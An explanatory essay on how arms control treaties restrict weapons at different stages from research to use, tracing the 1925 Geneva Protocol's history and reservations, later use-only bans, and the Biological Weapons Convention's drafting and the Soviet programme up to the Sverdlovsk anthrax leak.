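# What Arms Control Treaties Forbid: Development, Possession, Deployment or Use

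## What a treaty can forbid, from research to use

In arms control, states, often rivals, agree to restrain their own weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of agreements for the US Congress, defines it broadly as military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Disarmament is narrower and means eliminating a military capability. Even bitter rivals can want arms control agreements. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003) explains that the same forces serve for attack and defence, so each side tends to see the other's build-up as a sign of aggression and respond with its own.

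Arms control agreements differ in the weapons they cover and in the stage, from development to use, at which they restrict them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids states to use poison gas in war but lets them make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids developing, making, storing or using it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit but does not restrict nuclear arsenals on Earth.

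Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life they affect. Nonproliferation agreements come earliest and try to stop the underlying technology from spreading. Bans let states have the technology but forbid them to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Arms limitation treaties permit production but cap how many weapons a state may hold in peacetime. Rules on use come last and restrict or forbid firing the weapon in war. The scheme is a little coarse because each category covers several activities that a treaty can treat differently.

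### A nerve agent shell from laboratory to battlefield

An artillery shell filled with sarin, a nerve agent that kills by disabling the breathing muscles, begins with research. Chemists study organophosphorus compounds, which include many insecticides, and learn which are poisonous and why. A ban at this stage would forbid the inquiry itself, including much agricultural and medical chemistry. States have generally preferred to slow the spread of the technology needed to make weapons. Members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement dating from 1985, agree not to export technology that would help others make chemical or biological weapons, but the arrangement does not restrict research in their own laboratories.

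Development begins when engineers set out to turn the chemistry into a weapon by choosing an agent and designing a shell and fuse for it. A development ban forbids this work, and testing too, before any stock exists. By itself, though, it would not cover shells of an older design already in storage.

Testing means firing trial rounds on a range. In *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, a 2016 guide to the possible terms of a nuclear ban, Borrie, Caughley and colleagues treat testing as part of development but expect drafters to name it separately. A ban on tests alone prevents engineers from proving that a new design works but leaves them free to build a proven one. A test ban can also be partial. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests lawful.

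Production comes next, when a plant makes sarin in quantity and fills the shells. A production ban stops the stock from growing but does not shrink it. It also raises the question of whether to cover components, because a plant may buy or make ingredients that have civilian uses. Borrie and colleagues contrast these ingredients with the parts of cluster munitions, which seldom have any other use.

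The filled shells then go into a bunker. A treaty can forbid stockpiling them or possessing them, and lawyers distinguish between the two. Borrie and colleagues read stockpiling as physically storing a weapon, whoever owns it. Possession is physical control over it, with or without ownership. A possession ban forbids holding the shells at all, so a state that already has a stock must destroy it to comply.

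A government might next hand some of the shells to an ally. "Transfer" can mean moving an object, changing its owner, or both, and whether a treaty has been breached may depend on which meaning applies. In 2016 about 180 to 200 American nuclear warheads were in five other NATO countries. Critics called this a breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids the nuclear powers to transfer such weapons. Defenders replied that the United States still owned and controlled the warheads, so it had not transferred them.

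Deployment means moving the shells from storage to artillery units that are ready to fire them. A deployment limit caps or bans deployed weapons but leaves stored ones wholly or partly unrestricted. An emplacement ban would keep the shells out of a named area, such as a border zone, but let the owner keep any number elsewhere.

Use means firing the shell at an enemy. Several treaties forbid use without defining it, and Borrie and colleagues suggest the ordinary sense of employing a weapon in line with its intended purpose. That excludes tests and accidents, as well as threats, which treaties on particular weapons generally do not regulate. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids "any military preparations to use chemical weapons".

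A use ban covers only the last stage of this sequence. Under the Geneva Protocol alone, a state could lawfully take its shell through every stage up to the order to fire. Zanders (2025) notes in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the Protocol belongs to the laws of war and did not constrain states in acquiring or stockpiling chemical and biological weapons.

### The activity and the object

A treaty must specify both the acts it forbids, such as developing, storing or firing, and the weapons it covers. Drafters have defined those weapons in quite different ways.

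Treaties have mostly defined nuclear weapons by their physical properties. Those that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, regions whose states renounce these arms, define the weapon broadly as an explosive device capable of releasing nuclear energy. With one partial exception, the owner's purpose does not matter. Borrie and colleagues think this is workable because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium have few other uses. Toxic chemicals and microbes have many, so the conventions on chemical and biological weapons use a general purpose criterion, which bans an agent or chemical unless its type and quantity fit a peaceful or otherwise permitted purpose. The same substance can therefore be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Scharre and Lamberth point out that police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it on enemy troops.

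Other definitions depend on measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 covered ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 covers weapons that scatter explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms and is designed to seek out a single target, destroy itself if it fails, and also deactivate itself. Australia ensured that the wording exempted one of its own artillery shells. Scharre and Lamberth see some skill in this arrangement because the main rule is absolute and easy to remember, while the compromises are in the definitions.

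Drafters must also decide which equipment counts as part of the weapon. Nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties exclude a missile or aircraft if it can be separated from the warhead. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, includes equipment "specifically designed" for use directly with chemical munitions. That phrase would cover a special device for dispersing sarin, but presumably not an ordinary howitzer, which fires any shell of its calibre.

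A treaty can leave gaps in the weapons it covers or in the acts it forbids. The Hague Declaration of 1899 covered gas-filled projectiles but not the canisters from which Germany released gas in the First World War. The Outer Space Treaty leaves a gap in the acts it forbids. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, it does not prohibit launching ballistic missiles through space, even though they could carry weapons of mass destruction. A missile that crosses space on its way to a target is neither in orbit nor stationed there.

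### Verbs that overlap

The stages also overlap. Making a small batch of sarin for firing trials is both development and production. Lawyers have argued for decades over how much nuclear research a state may do before it has begun to "manufacture" a weapon under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

"Deploy" causes the most confusion. Diplomats often use it interchangeably with "station", but the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created the South Pacific nuclear-free zone in 1985, defines stationing broadly enough to include transport on land, stockpiling and storage as well as deployment. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, defines deployment much more narrowly. Under that treaty, a deployed warhead is roughly one that is in a launcher or that the owner plans to put there. In laws and company policies on artificial intelligence, to deploy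 a model usually means to release it as a product or service. An analogy between the two fields will go wrong if it ignores that a deployed missile is waiting for use while a deployed AI model is already in use.

Even the meaning of "use" is disputed. Some participants in the nuclear debate say that a state "uses" its arsenal every day, because the weapons influence other governments merely by existing. Borrie and colleagues reject this as a matter of law, and note that nobody made the equivalent argument when states negotiated other weapons bans.

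### Ten treaties and their verbs

The table lists what ten treaties forbid. The rows for the Geneva Protocol, the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the two conventions on biological and chemical weapons use the verbs in the treaty articles. The other five rows follow the descriptions in Scharre and Lamberth.

| Treaty | Year of signature | What parties may not do | Object | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
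| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Use in war | Poisonous and other gases; bacteriological methods | Use ban |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Establish bases, hold manoeuvres, test weapons, set off nuclear explosions | All military measures south of 60° South | Emplacement ban |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Place in orbit, install on celestial bodies, station in space | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | Emplacement ban |
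| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Place on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | Emplacement ban |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain, transfer | Biological and toxin weapons | Development and possession ban |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Deploy beyond agreed limits | Defences against ballistic missiles | Deployment limit |
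| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | Possess | Ground-launched missiles with a range of 500–5,500 km | Possession ban |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer, use, prepare to use | Chemical weapons | Development, possession and use ban |
| Mine Ban Convention | 1997 | Develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, use | Anti-personnel mines | Development, possession and use ban |
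| New START | 2010 | Exceed agreed numbers | Strategic nuclear weapons and their launchers | Deployment limit |

None of the ten treaties forbids research as such. The design labels are also less precise than the treaty texts. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) reserves the whole continent for peaceful purposes, which bans far more than the placing of weapons. The Outer Space Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* in outer space, also reserves the moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, and forbids military bases, military manoeuvres and weapons tests there. In open space, its arms clause covers only weapons of mass destruction.

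The row for the Biological Weapons Convention omits "use". Scharre and Lamberth list the treaty among those that ban use, but the summary of Article I in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists only developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining. Both descriptions are defensible. A state that keeps no biological weapons has none to use, and Borrie and colleagues record that the parties have since agreed to read the convention as though it also prohibited use. The Geneva Protocol already prohibited it.

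### Who is bound, and how to compare the designs

A treaty binds its states parties, meaning the states that have formally consented to it and for which it is in force. Signing a treaty usually does not make a state a party until its government confirms its consent through ratification. A state that did not sign can generally join later by accession. Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961, once all of them had ratified it. Obligations under the *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925) are narrower still, because the parties accept them only "as between themselves". The Protocol had 146 parties on 1 April 2025, according to Zanders. A state outside a treaty cannot breach it, but the same rule may bind that state as customary international law, the body of rules that states generally follow and regard as law.

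A state may also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some of the treaty's effect on that state. Parties to the same treaty can therefore have different obligations. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, for example, declared that the Geneva Protocol would cease to bind them if another state failed to respect it.

We can compare treaty designs as different as a ban on use and a cap on missiles by asking whether others can detect a breach, how fast a party can break out, and what keeps parties compliant.

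Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. The evidence may come from inspectors, as in Antarctica, where observers from certain parties may enter any station at any time. It may also come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring, used without the other side's help. Judging the evidence is a separate task, because a photograph of a chemical plant does not establish what the plant is for.

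Breakout is a move from a lawful position to a militarily useful amount of whatever the treaty forbids or limits. Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to make that move and its having that amount. A government can break out in secret while it remains a party, or openly after it withdraws, which the Outer Space Treaty permits on one year's notice. The lawful starting position may include finished warheads in storage under a deployment limit, but may be little more than some trained chemists and a pesticide factory under a development ban.

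A party complies with a treaty when its conduct matches its obligations. A government that might gain from a breach may still comply because it fears that an enemy will reply in kind, or because it expects to be caught and punished. Another government may comply because it has little wish for the weapon, in which case its compliance is little evidence of the treaty's effect. Compliance depends on what the treaty's text forbids, so a state with thousands of gas shells can comply fully with the Geneva Protocol, which bans using them in war but not possessing them.

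## Bans on use alone: the 1925 Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol left states free to make and store poison gas, although its negotiators had started with a broader ban in mind. The United States came to the 1925 conference asking for an end to gas exports, and a treaty already forbade Germany to hold any gas. The delegates settled on a ban on use because gas warfare relied on the same ingredients and factories as the ordinary chemical industry, which made gas difficult to control at any earlier stage.

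### The Hague and Versailles

In 1899 twenty-six states met in The Hague, chiefly to limit armaments. They agreed on no limits, but they wrote down the customs of war. Zanders finds that they banned poison and poisoned weapons without discussion but argued at length over gas, which they saw as a product of modern science, whereas poison seemed natural and primitive. The American naval delegate objected that nobody had yet tried gas, and that it might decide a war without causing needless suffering. The United States refused to sign the declaration on gas, and Britain then refused because the text lacked consensus.

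In April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres. The declaration's wording did not cover cylinders, but it clearly covered the gas shells that both sides soon fired. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an essay on Zanders's research site, *The Trench*, gives the official British count of 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062 died. Advocates of gas cited that death rate of 3.3 per cent as evidence that it was a humane weapon. Documents declassified later showed that the official statistics had left out whole categories of victims.

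The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 was much stricter. Articles 171 and 172 forbade Germany to possess, manufacture or import chemical weapons, and obliged it to disclose how it had made them. But the victors imposed these terms on a defeated country and kept their own gas programmes, so the treaty showed little about what governments might accept for themselves.

### Why the negotiators left stocks alone

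In 1920 Britain raised the question of gas in the League of Nations. The League's military advisers replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than some accepted methods of warfare if armies used it only against soldiers. Zanders records that they also thought limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. A French delegate, René Viviani, argued that nobody could stop the use of gas without stopping its manufacture, which would be even harder than stopping the manufacture of guns.

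Experts from five naval powers concluded at the Washington Conference of 1921–22 that no government could restrict or supervise research into new gases. Most also thought it impractical to limit the manufacture of chemicals widely used in peacetime. They proposed banning the use of gas against cities but allowing it against troops. The American delegation rejected this proposal, although its own experts had supported it, and called for a complete ban on the use of gas in war. The five powers signed a treaty containing the ban, but it never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

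The Geneva conference of 1925 was about the arms trade, so the American delegate, Theodore Burton, framed his first proposal as a ban on exporting gas. A technical committee drew on the opinions of scientists the League had consulted. According to The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the French professor André Mayer had said that making war gases differed very little from making pharmaceuticals. Enrique Zanetti, a chemist at Columbia University, thought chemical factories could switch to war production almost overnight.

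An export ban would also have been unfair, because states with a chemical industry could still make their own gas, while states without one could no longer buy it to answer an attack. Turkey's delegate argued that the victim of a gas attack should be free to reply with gas. The committee concluded that trade controls would achieve nothing until all states had agreed not to use gas.

Zanders concludes from this in The Trench that no other activity could legally be restricted without a global ban on use. That seems too strong, since Versailles had restricted possession without one. But it does describe what formally equal states, some with large chemical industries and some with none, were prepared to sign in 1925.

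On 5 June the conference agreed to adapt the Washington text as a separate protocol, open to every state. The drafters left out germ weapons, which Poland had asked the conference to include. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland objected on 8 June that germs were cheap to produce in secret and that their users could not contain them. The delegates then put germ weapons back in the text, and they signed the protocol on 17 June.

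### What the text forbids

The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) fits on one page in the treaty database of the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the preamble, the parties note that public opinion and earlier treaties have condemned the use of gas in war. In the operative sentence, they accept the prohibition on using gas, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and agree to be bound "as between themselves". They also promise to encourage other states to join.

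The Protocol does not define a gas or provide for inspections, complaints or penalties. The scope of the ban is also uncertain because the English and French versions, both authentic, differ. The English covers asphyxiating, poisonous "or other gases", while the French title in the United Nations' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1972) has "ou similaires", or similar ones. The English wording more readily covers tear gas, and governments argued for decades over whether the Protocol banned its use in war.

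The Protocol bans use only "in war" and binds its parties only "as between themselves", so it also leaves many people unprotected. Zanders notes that it does not restrain a party fighting a state that has not joined, a colony or an insurgent group. Spain was using gas against Berber rebels in Morocco when it signed, and continued until 1927. Egypt, a party since 1928, used gas in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, before Yemen joined in 1971. Whether the ban now covers such cases depends on customary international law, not the 1925 text.

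### From a ban on use to a promise of no first use

France ratified the Protocol first, in May 1926, with a reservation that many other states copied. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the reservation meant that the Protocol bound France only in its relations with other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, failed to observe it.

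If two states with such reservations go to war, the Protocol forbids them only to use gas first. If one fires gas shells, the other may lawfully respond with gas.

The clause on allies widens the exception. If state A is fighting B and C, and C uses gas, A may use gas against B even though B has used none. A does not have to be the victim of C's attack, so one attack by a minor ally could free several states from the ban at once.

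A state without chemical weapons has little use for a right to retaliate with them, because it needs time to build plants, fill shells and train troops, and it might lose the war meanwhile. A government that intends to rely on its reservation therefore has good reason to stockpile in peacetime, as the Protocol allows. Its neighbours cannot tell from the stockpile whether it plans to retaliate or to strike first, so they have a reason to stockpile too. The Trench's 2015 essay reports that the share of independent states with an offensive chemical weapons programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War.

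Development also continued. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban*, the Protocol failed to prevent the invention of nerve agents because it allowed states to produce new weapons. German chemists discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936, seven years after Germany joined the Protocol. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to turn that discovery into a weapon, but the Protocol did not.

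Lawyers can disagree about how much the reservations changed states' legal obligations. Zanders reads the Protocol as a contract, under which a breach by one side frees the other even without a reservation. On that reading, Germany and Italy, which made no reservations, had the same right to retaliate as France. On a stricter reading, the ban would bind them whatever the enemy did. In practice, governments planned on the assumption that they could retaliate.

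The number of remaining reservations depends on how one counts. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026, lists 23 states with reservations, including China, India, Israel, North Korea and the United States. Not all of the 23 have reserved a right to retaliate. In a US list of parties reproduced by ProCon, Syria's only reservation concerns its refusal to recognise Israel, while the US reservation covers retaliation with chemical agents but not biological agents. Several former colonies took over the Protocol from Britain or the Netherlands without making clear whether they kept those countries' reservations.

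Ireland withdrew its reservations in 1972 and France in 1996. The UN General Assembly has asked the remaining states to do the same, in a resolution quoted in the United Nations' *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The reservations have already lost much of their legal effect, because all of the 23 states on NTI's list except Israel and North Korea have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids them to use chemical weapons even in retaliation.

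### Ethiopia, China and Iran

Italy joined the Protocol in 1928. Ethiopia became a party on 7 October 1935, four days after Italian troops invaded, according to the Dutch government's register of parties, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*. From December 1935, Italian aircraft dropped mustard agent, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs, on soldiers and civilians. Estimates of the total range from 300 to 500 tonnes. Italy defended its conduct as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, including the killing of a captured airman, but Ethiopia had not used gas and had none. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but they did not cover oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936.

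Japan signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so the Protocol did not bind it as a treaty when it invaded China in 1937. China had been a party since 1929, but this gave it no treaty protection against a non-party. Over the following years, Japanese forces used tear gas, vomiting agents and mustard agent in more than a thousand attacks, by Chinese counts. They also spread plague, notably over the city of Ningbo in 1940. Chinese forces could not retaliate on a similar scale.

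The clearest breach was Iraq's use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Both states had been parties to the Protocol for about half a century. Iraq had reserved the right to retaliate, but Iran had not used gas first, so the reservation did not apply. Iraq began using mustard agent on a large scale in 1983 and tabun in 1984, the first known use of a nerve agent in battle. It later told UN inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard agent, 140 tonnes of tabun and 600 tonnes of sarin. Chemical weapons killed or injured some 100,000 Iranians. In 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq's chemical attacks but imposed no penalty, and the attacks continued until the war ended.

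### Restraint between armed rivals

The main European belligerents of the Second World War did not use gas against each other's armies on any scale, although they had large stocks of it. Commonly cited estimates put wartime stocks at about 135,000 tons in the United States, 70,000 in Germany (including roughly 12,000 tons of tabun) and 40,000 in Britain. German forces did use toxic smoke and gas against Soviet soldiers and civilians in tunnels and quarries around the Black Sea. Germany also murdered victims of the Holocaust in gas chambers on an enormous scale, so its restraint on the battlefield can hardly have come from a general revulsion at killing with gas.

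Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation for why Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Britain and Germany each declared in 1939 that they would observe the Protocol if the enemy did. In May 1942 Winston Churchill threatened to drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The Allies kept chemical weapons close to the front so they could carry out such threats. When German bombers hit the Italian port of Bari in December 1943, they sank an American ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The leaking agent injured more than 600 people and killed over 80. German leaders also suspected, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents.

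Italy, Japan and Iraq all used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with comparable weapons, which supports this explanation. The explanation fits the Pacific war less well. By 1945 Japan had almost no way of striking American cities, and neither country was a party to the Protocol, yet the United States did not use gas on the Japanese islands.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on military organisations. Gas contaminates ground that an advancing army must cross, and it burdens the attacker's troops with masks and protective clothing. German commanders who had built their doctrine around rapid movement saw little use for it. British and German officers had also neglected gas in their planning, so both armies were poorly prepared to use it early in the war. Poor preparation is a weaker explanation for why they did not use gas in 1944, when stocks were very large.

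Richard Price, also a political scientist, argues that the ban itself mattered because it set gas apart from other weapons. Using gas required a political decision that using high explosives did not, and officers had less reason to plan around a weapon they might never be allowed to use. Franklin Roosevelt publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, although no treaty required it.

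British records count against a strong version of Price's argument. In 1940, with the Protocol in force, British commanders prepared to spray mustard agent on invading troops, which would have been first use. In July 1944 Churchill asked for a study of gas attacks on Germany and dismissed moral objections as absurd. His military staff advised against such attacks on practical grounds, including the likelihood of German retaliation. These explanations can all be partly true, but fear of retaliation seems to have mattered most between the European powers once both sides had large stocks. If so, the stockpiles that the Protocol did not prohibit helped to enforce its ban on use.

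### Investigating alleged use

The Protocol contains no procedure for investigating suspected violations. In 1984 the UN Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran, where they examined patients, took samples and identified mustard agent and tabun. A later team concluded in 1986 that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons. In 1987 the General Assembly made such investigations a standing arrangement, now called the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Zanders regards the Protocol as its legal foundation.

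Any UN member can report a suspected chemical or biological attack to the Secretary-General, who decides whether to investigate. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectorate, so each team is assembled from lists of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The team interviews witnesses, examines victims, and collects environmental samples and fragments of munitions. Laboratories then analyse the samples, and the Secretary-General passes the report to the UN's members.

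A team investigating alleged use needs the consent of the state whose territory it wants to enter. It also needs to arrive quickly, because agents break down, victims recover or die, and people move the remains of weapons. Investigators reached Mozambique in 1992 about two months after an alleged chemical attack and could not establish what had happened.

Even good samples may not identify the attacker. A laboratory can show that a victim was exposed to sarin, but investigators need evidence about the munition, its flight path and who controlled the launch site to determine who fired it. They may also lack the authority to name the attacker. The team that confirmed the use of sarin near Damascus in 2013 had a mandate to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to identify who was responsible.

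Biological attacks pose a further problem because an outbreak may be natural or accidental. Investigators must first show that it was deliberate, perhaps by comparing the microbe's genes with known strains and tracing how the first patients caught it. The Mechanism matters most for biological attacks because no international organisation has inspectors for biological weapons. The Secretary-General has never used it to investigate an alleged biological attack, so nobody knows how well it would work.

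### Weather as a weapon, and lasers that blind

Two later agreements also ban use without banning possession. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 followed the disclosure that the United States had seeded clouds over South-East Asia to flood enemy supply routes. It forbids the "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that manipulate natural processes, for example to cause earthquakes or change the weather. The ban applies only if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe and are used to damage another party to the convention. Under an agreed understanding, "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" means months, or about a season.

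The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention protects only other parties, just as the Geneva Protocol binds its parties only "as between themselves". It does not forbid research, development or possession, and it expressly leaves peaceful modification of the environment unrestricted. A ban on the techniques themselves would also have prohibited cloud seeding for farmers. A party that suspects a breach may complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. No party has ever lodged such a complaint, but few states have had a workable weapon of this kind, so the absence of complaints is little evidence of the rule's strength.

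The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is part of a wider convention on conventional weapons. Article 1 forbids parties to use lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to eyes with ordinary corrective lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The article also forbids parties to transfer these weapons to any state or non-state group. The text does not mention development, production or stockpiling, so a party may make blinding lasers for itself.

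Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the drafters wrote the definition to protect those uses. Article 3 exempts blindness caused incidentally by legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment. A commander therefore breaks the rule by using a laser designed to blind, but not necessarily by blinding someone with a rangefinder. Investigators would have to examine the device and its design history as well as the injury.

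The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers was also adopted before any army had come to depend on the weapons it covered. When the Geneva Protocol was signed in 1925, armies had years of experience with gas and factories that could make it. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale, and the United States was developing laser systems that could damage eyes. The United States cancelled one of its programmes that autumn, and the Chinese manufacturer later stopped production, although the 1995 protocol did not require either step.

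## Bans on development and stockpiling without inspection: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol forbade its parties to use biological weapons in war but not to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its parties to make or keep such weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*, the BWC has 189 parties. It has no inspectorate to check whether they comply.

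### The five verbs of Article I

Article I commits each party "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. Developing one includes choosing a strain that survives in air and designing a sprayer for it. Producing means growing the agent, and stockpiling means storing it for later. "Otherwise acquire" covers purchases and gifts, so a state cannot avoid the ban by having an ally grow the agent. "Retain" covers any biological weapons a state already held when it joined. Article II gave the first parties nine months to destroy these or convert them to peaceful use. Article III forbids parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone make them.

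The words "never in any circumstances" also bar parties to the BWC from keeping biological weapons to retaliate in kind. Many states had reserved the right to such retaliation under the Geneva Protocol.

The BWC uses a general purpose criterion instead of a list of banned germs. The criterion covers agents and toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful ends. A public health laboratory may therefore keep a few millilitres of a virulent anthrax culture to test a vaccine. If a military plant grows the same strain by the tonne, dries it and mills it into particles small enough to lodge in the lungs, it breaks Article I, because no vaccine trial needs such a quantity in such a form. Even a single vial is unlawful if its owner keeps it only as seed stock for a weapon.

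In 1975 a US Senate committee learned that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after President Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. The CIA could not lawfully hold the toxin, but medical researchers could, and some of it later went to them.

The criterion still covers agents that genetic engineering has made possible since 1972, which a list drawn up that year would have missed. In 1996 the parties could simply declare that Article I applies to agents "naturally or artificially created or altered". The drawback is that an observer who finds a culture must also find out its intended use to judge whether the treaty forbids it.

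### Research and use

Article I does not mention research. The draft that Britain presented in July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this out of the text they agreed in 1971. A laboratory may therefore study how anthrax spores infect the lung, although the findings could help a weapon designer as much as a vaccine maker. The BWC does not define the point at which such work becomes development. Lawyers tend to look for signs of a weapon, such as work on munitions or on keeping an agent alive in a spray. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) added one marker, noting that open-air releases of pathogens without a peaceful justification are inconsistent with Article I.

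Much depends on where each government draws the line between permitted and forbidden work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agent, to learn how well it worked. The Pentagon had also assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials called both projects defensive. Critics answered that the convention's exception for protective purposes applies to agents and toxins, but not to its separate ban on delivery equipment designed for hostile use. The officials could reply that they had designed their copy for study, not attack, but Washington would probably not accept that explanation from Iraq.

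Article I does not mention use either, although the British draft did. Several governments feared that a second ban on use would cast doubt on the one in the Geneva Protocol. In 1996 Iran proposed amending the BWC to ban use explicitly. The other parties preferred a declaration, and the BWC Review Conference affirmed that any use of biological agents inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". The declaration did not change the text, but treaty law gives considerable weight to an interpretation that all parties agree on.

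### Why the drafters left out inspections

Diplomats had long dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and in 1969 the Soviet Union wanted to continue doing so, warning that a separate treaty on biological weapons might intensify the chemical arms race. Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons first, and the United States agreed. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* explains the American reasoning. Many states kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Biological weapons had no comparable place in their arsenals, so states could ban them without first solving the harder problem of chemical weapons.

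Fred Mulley, the minister who presented the British draft, told the conference that verification in the usual sense was impossible. The agents were mostly the same ones that medicine needed, and a building no bigger than a large garage could produce a militarily significant amount. Mulley still thought the ban was worth having. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its territory throughout the Cold War.

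On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally and confined the American programme to defensive research. The officials who reviewed the policy had found germs slow and unpredictable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The weapons programme also carried some risk of showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Because the United States had decided to disarm with or without a treaty, it gave up little by signing one it could not verify, and it gained from any restraint the treaty placed on others.

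In March 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons, and it soon agreed on a text with the United States. France abstained when the UN General Assembly commended the text that December, partly because it considered the controls inadequate.

Under Article V of the BWC, parties consult one another about problems, and under Article VI a party may complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Any permanent member can veto an investigation, however, so a complaint against the United States or the Soviet Union was unlikely to lead to one.

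### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme just as it was joining the BWC. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, put the programme's total staff at about 60,000 at its peak. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. By Alibek's account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year if war came. Such figures from insiders are hard to check, but historians who have worked with Soviet documents and other former staff also describe an enormous programme.

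On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. People downwind began to die within days. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB seized hospital records. The Soviet government gave the same explanation when the United States asked for one in 1980, and Soviet doctors repeated it to American audiences in 1988. Some Western scientists found it plausible because anthrax does occur in livestock in the region.

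Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. These showed chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax, whereas tainted meat would mainly have harmed the gut. In 1992 and 1993 the American biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been at the time. Most had been in a narrow strip running south-east from the plant, in line with the wind on 2 April, and livestock had died in villages further along it. The team identified 66 deaths. *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, a speech published by the New Paradigms Forum, gives a figure of more than 100 but has no list of victims like the one Meselson's team compiled.

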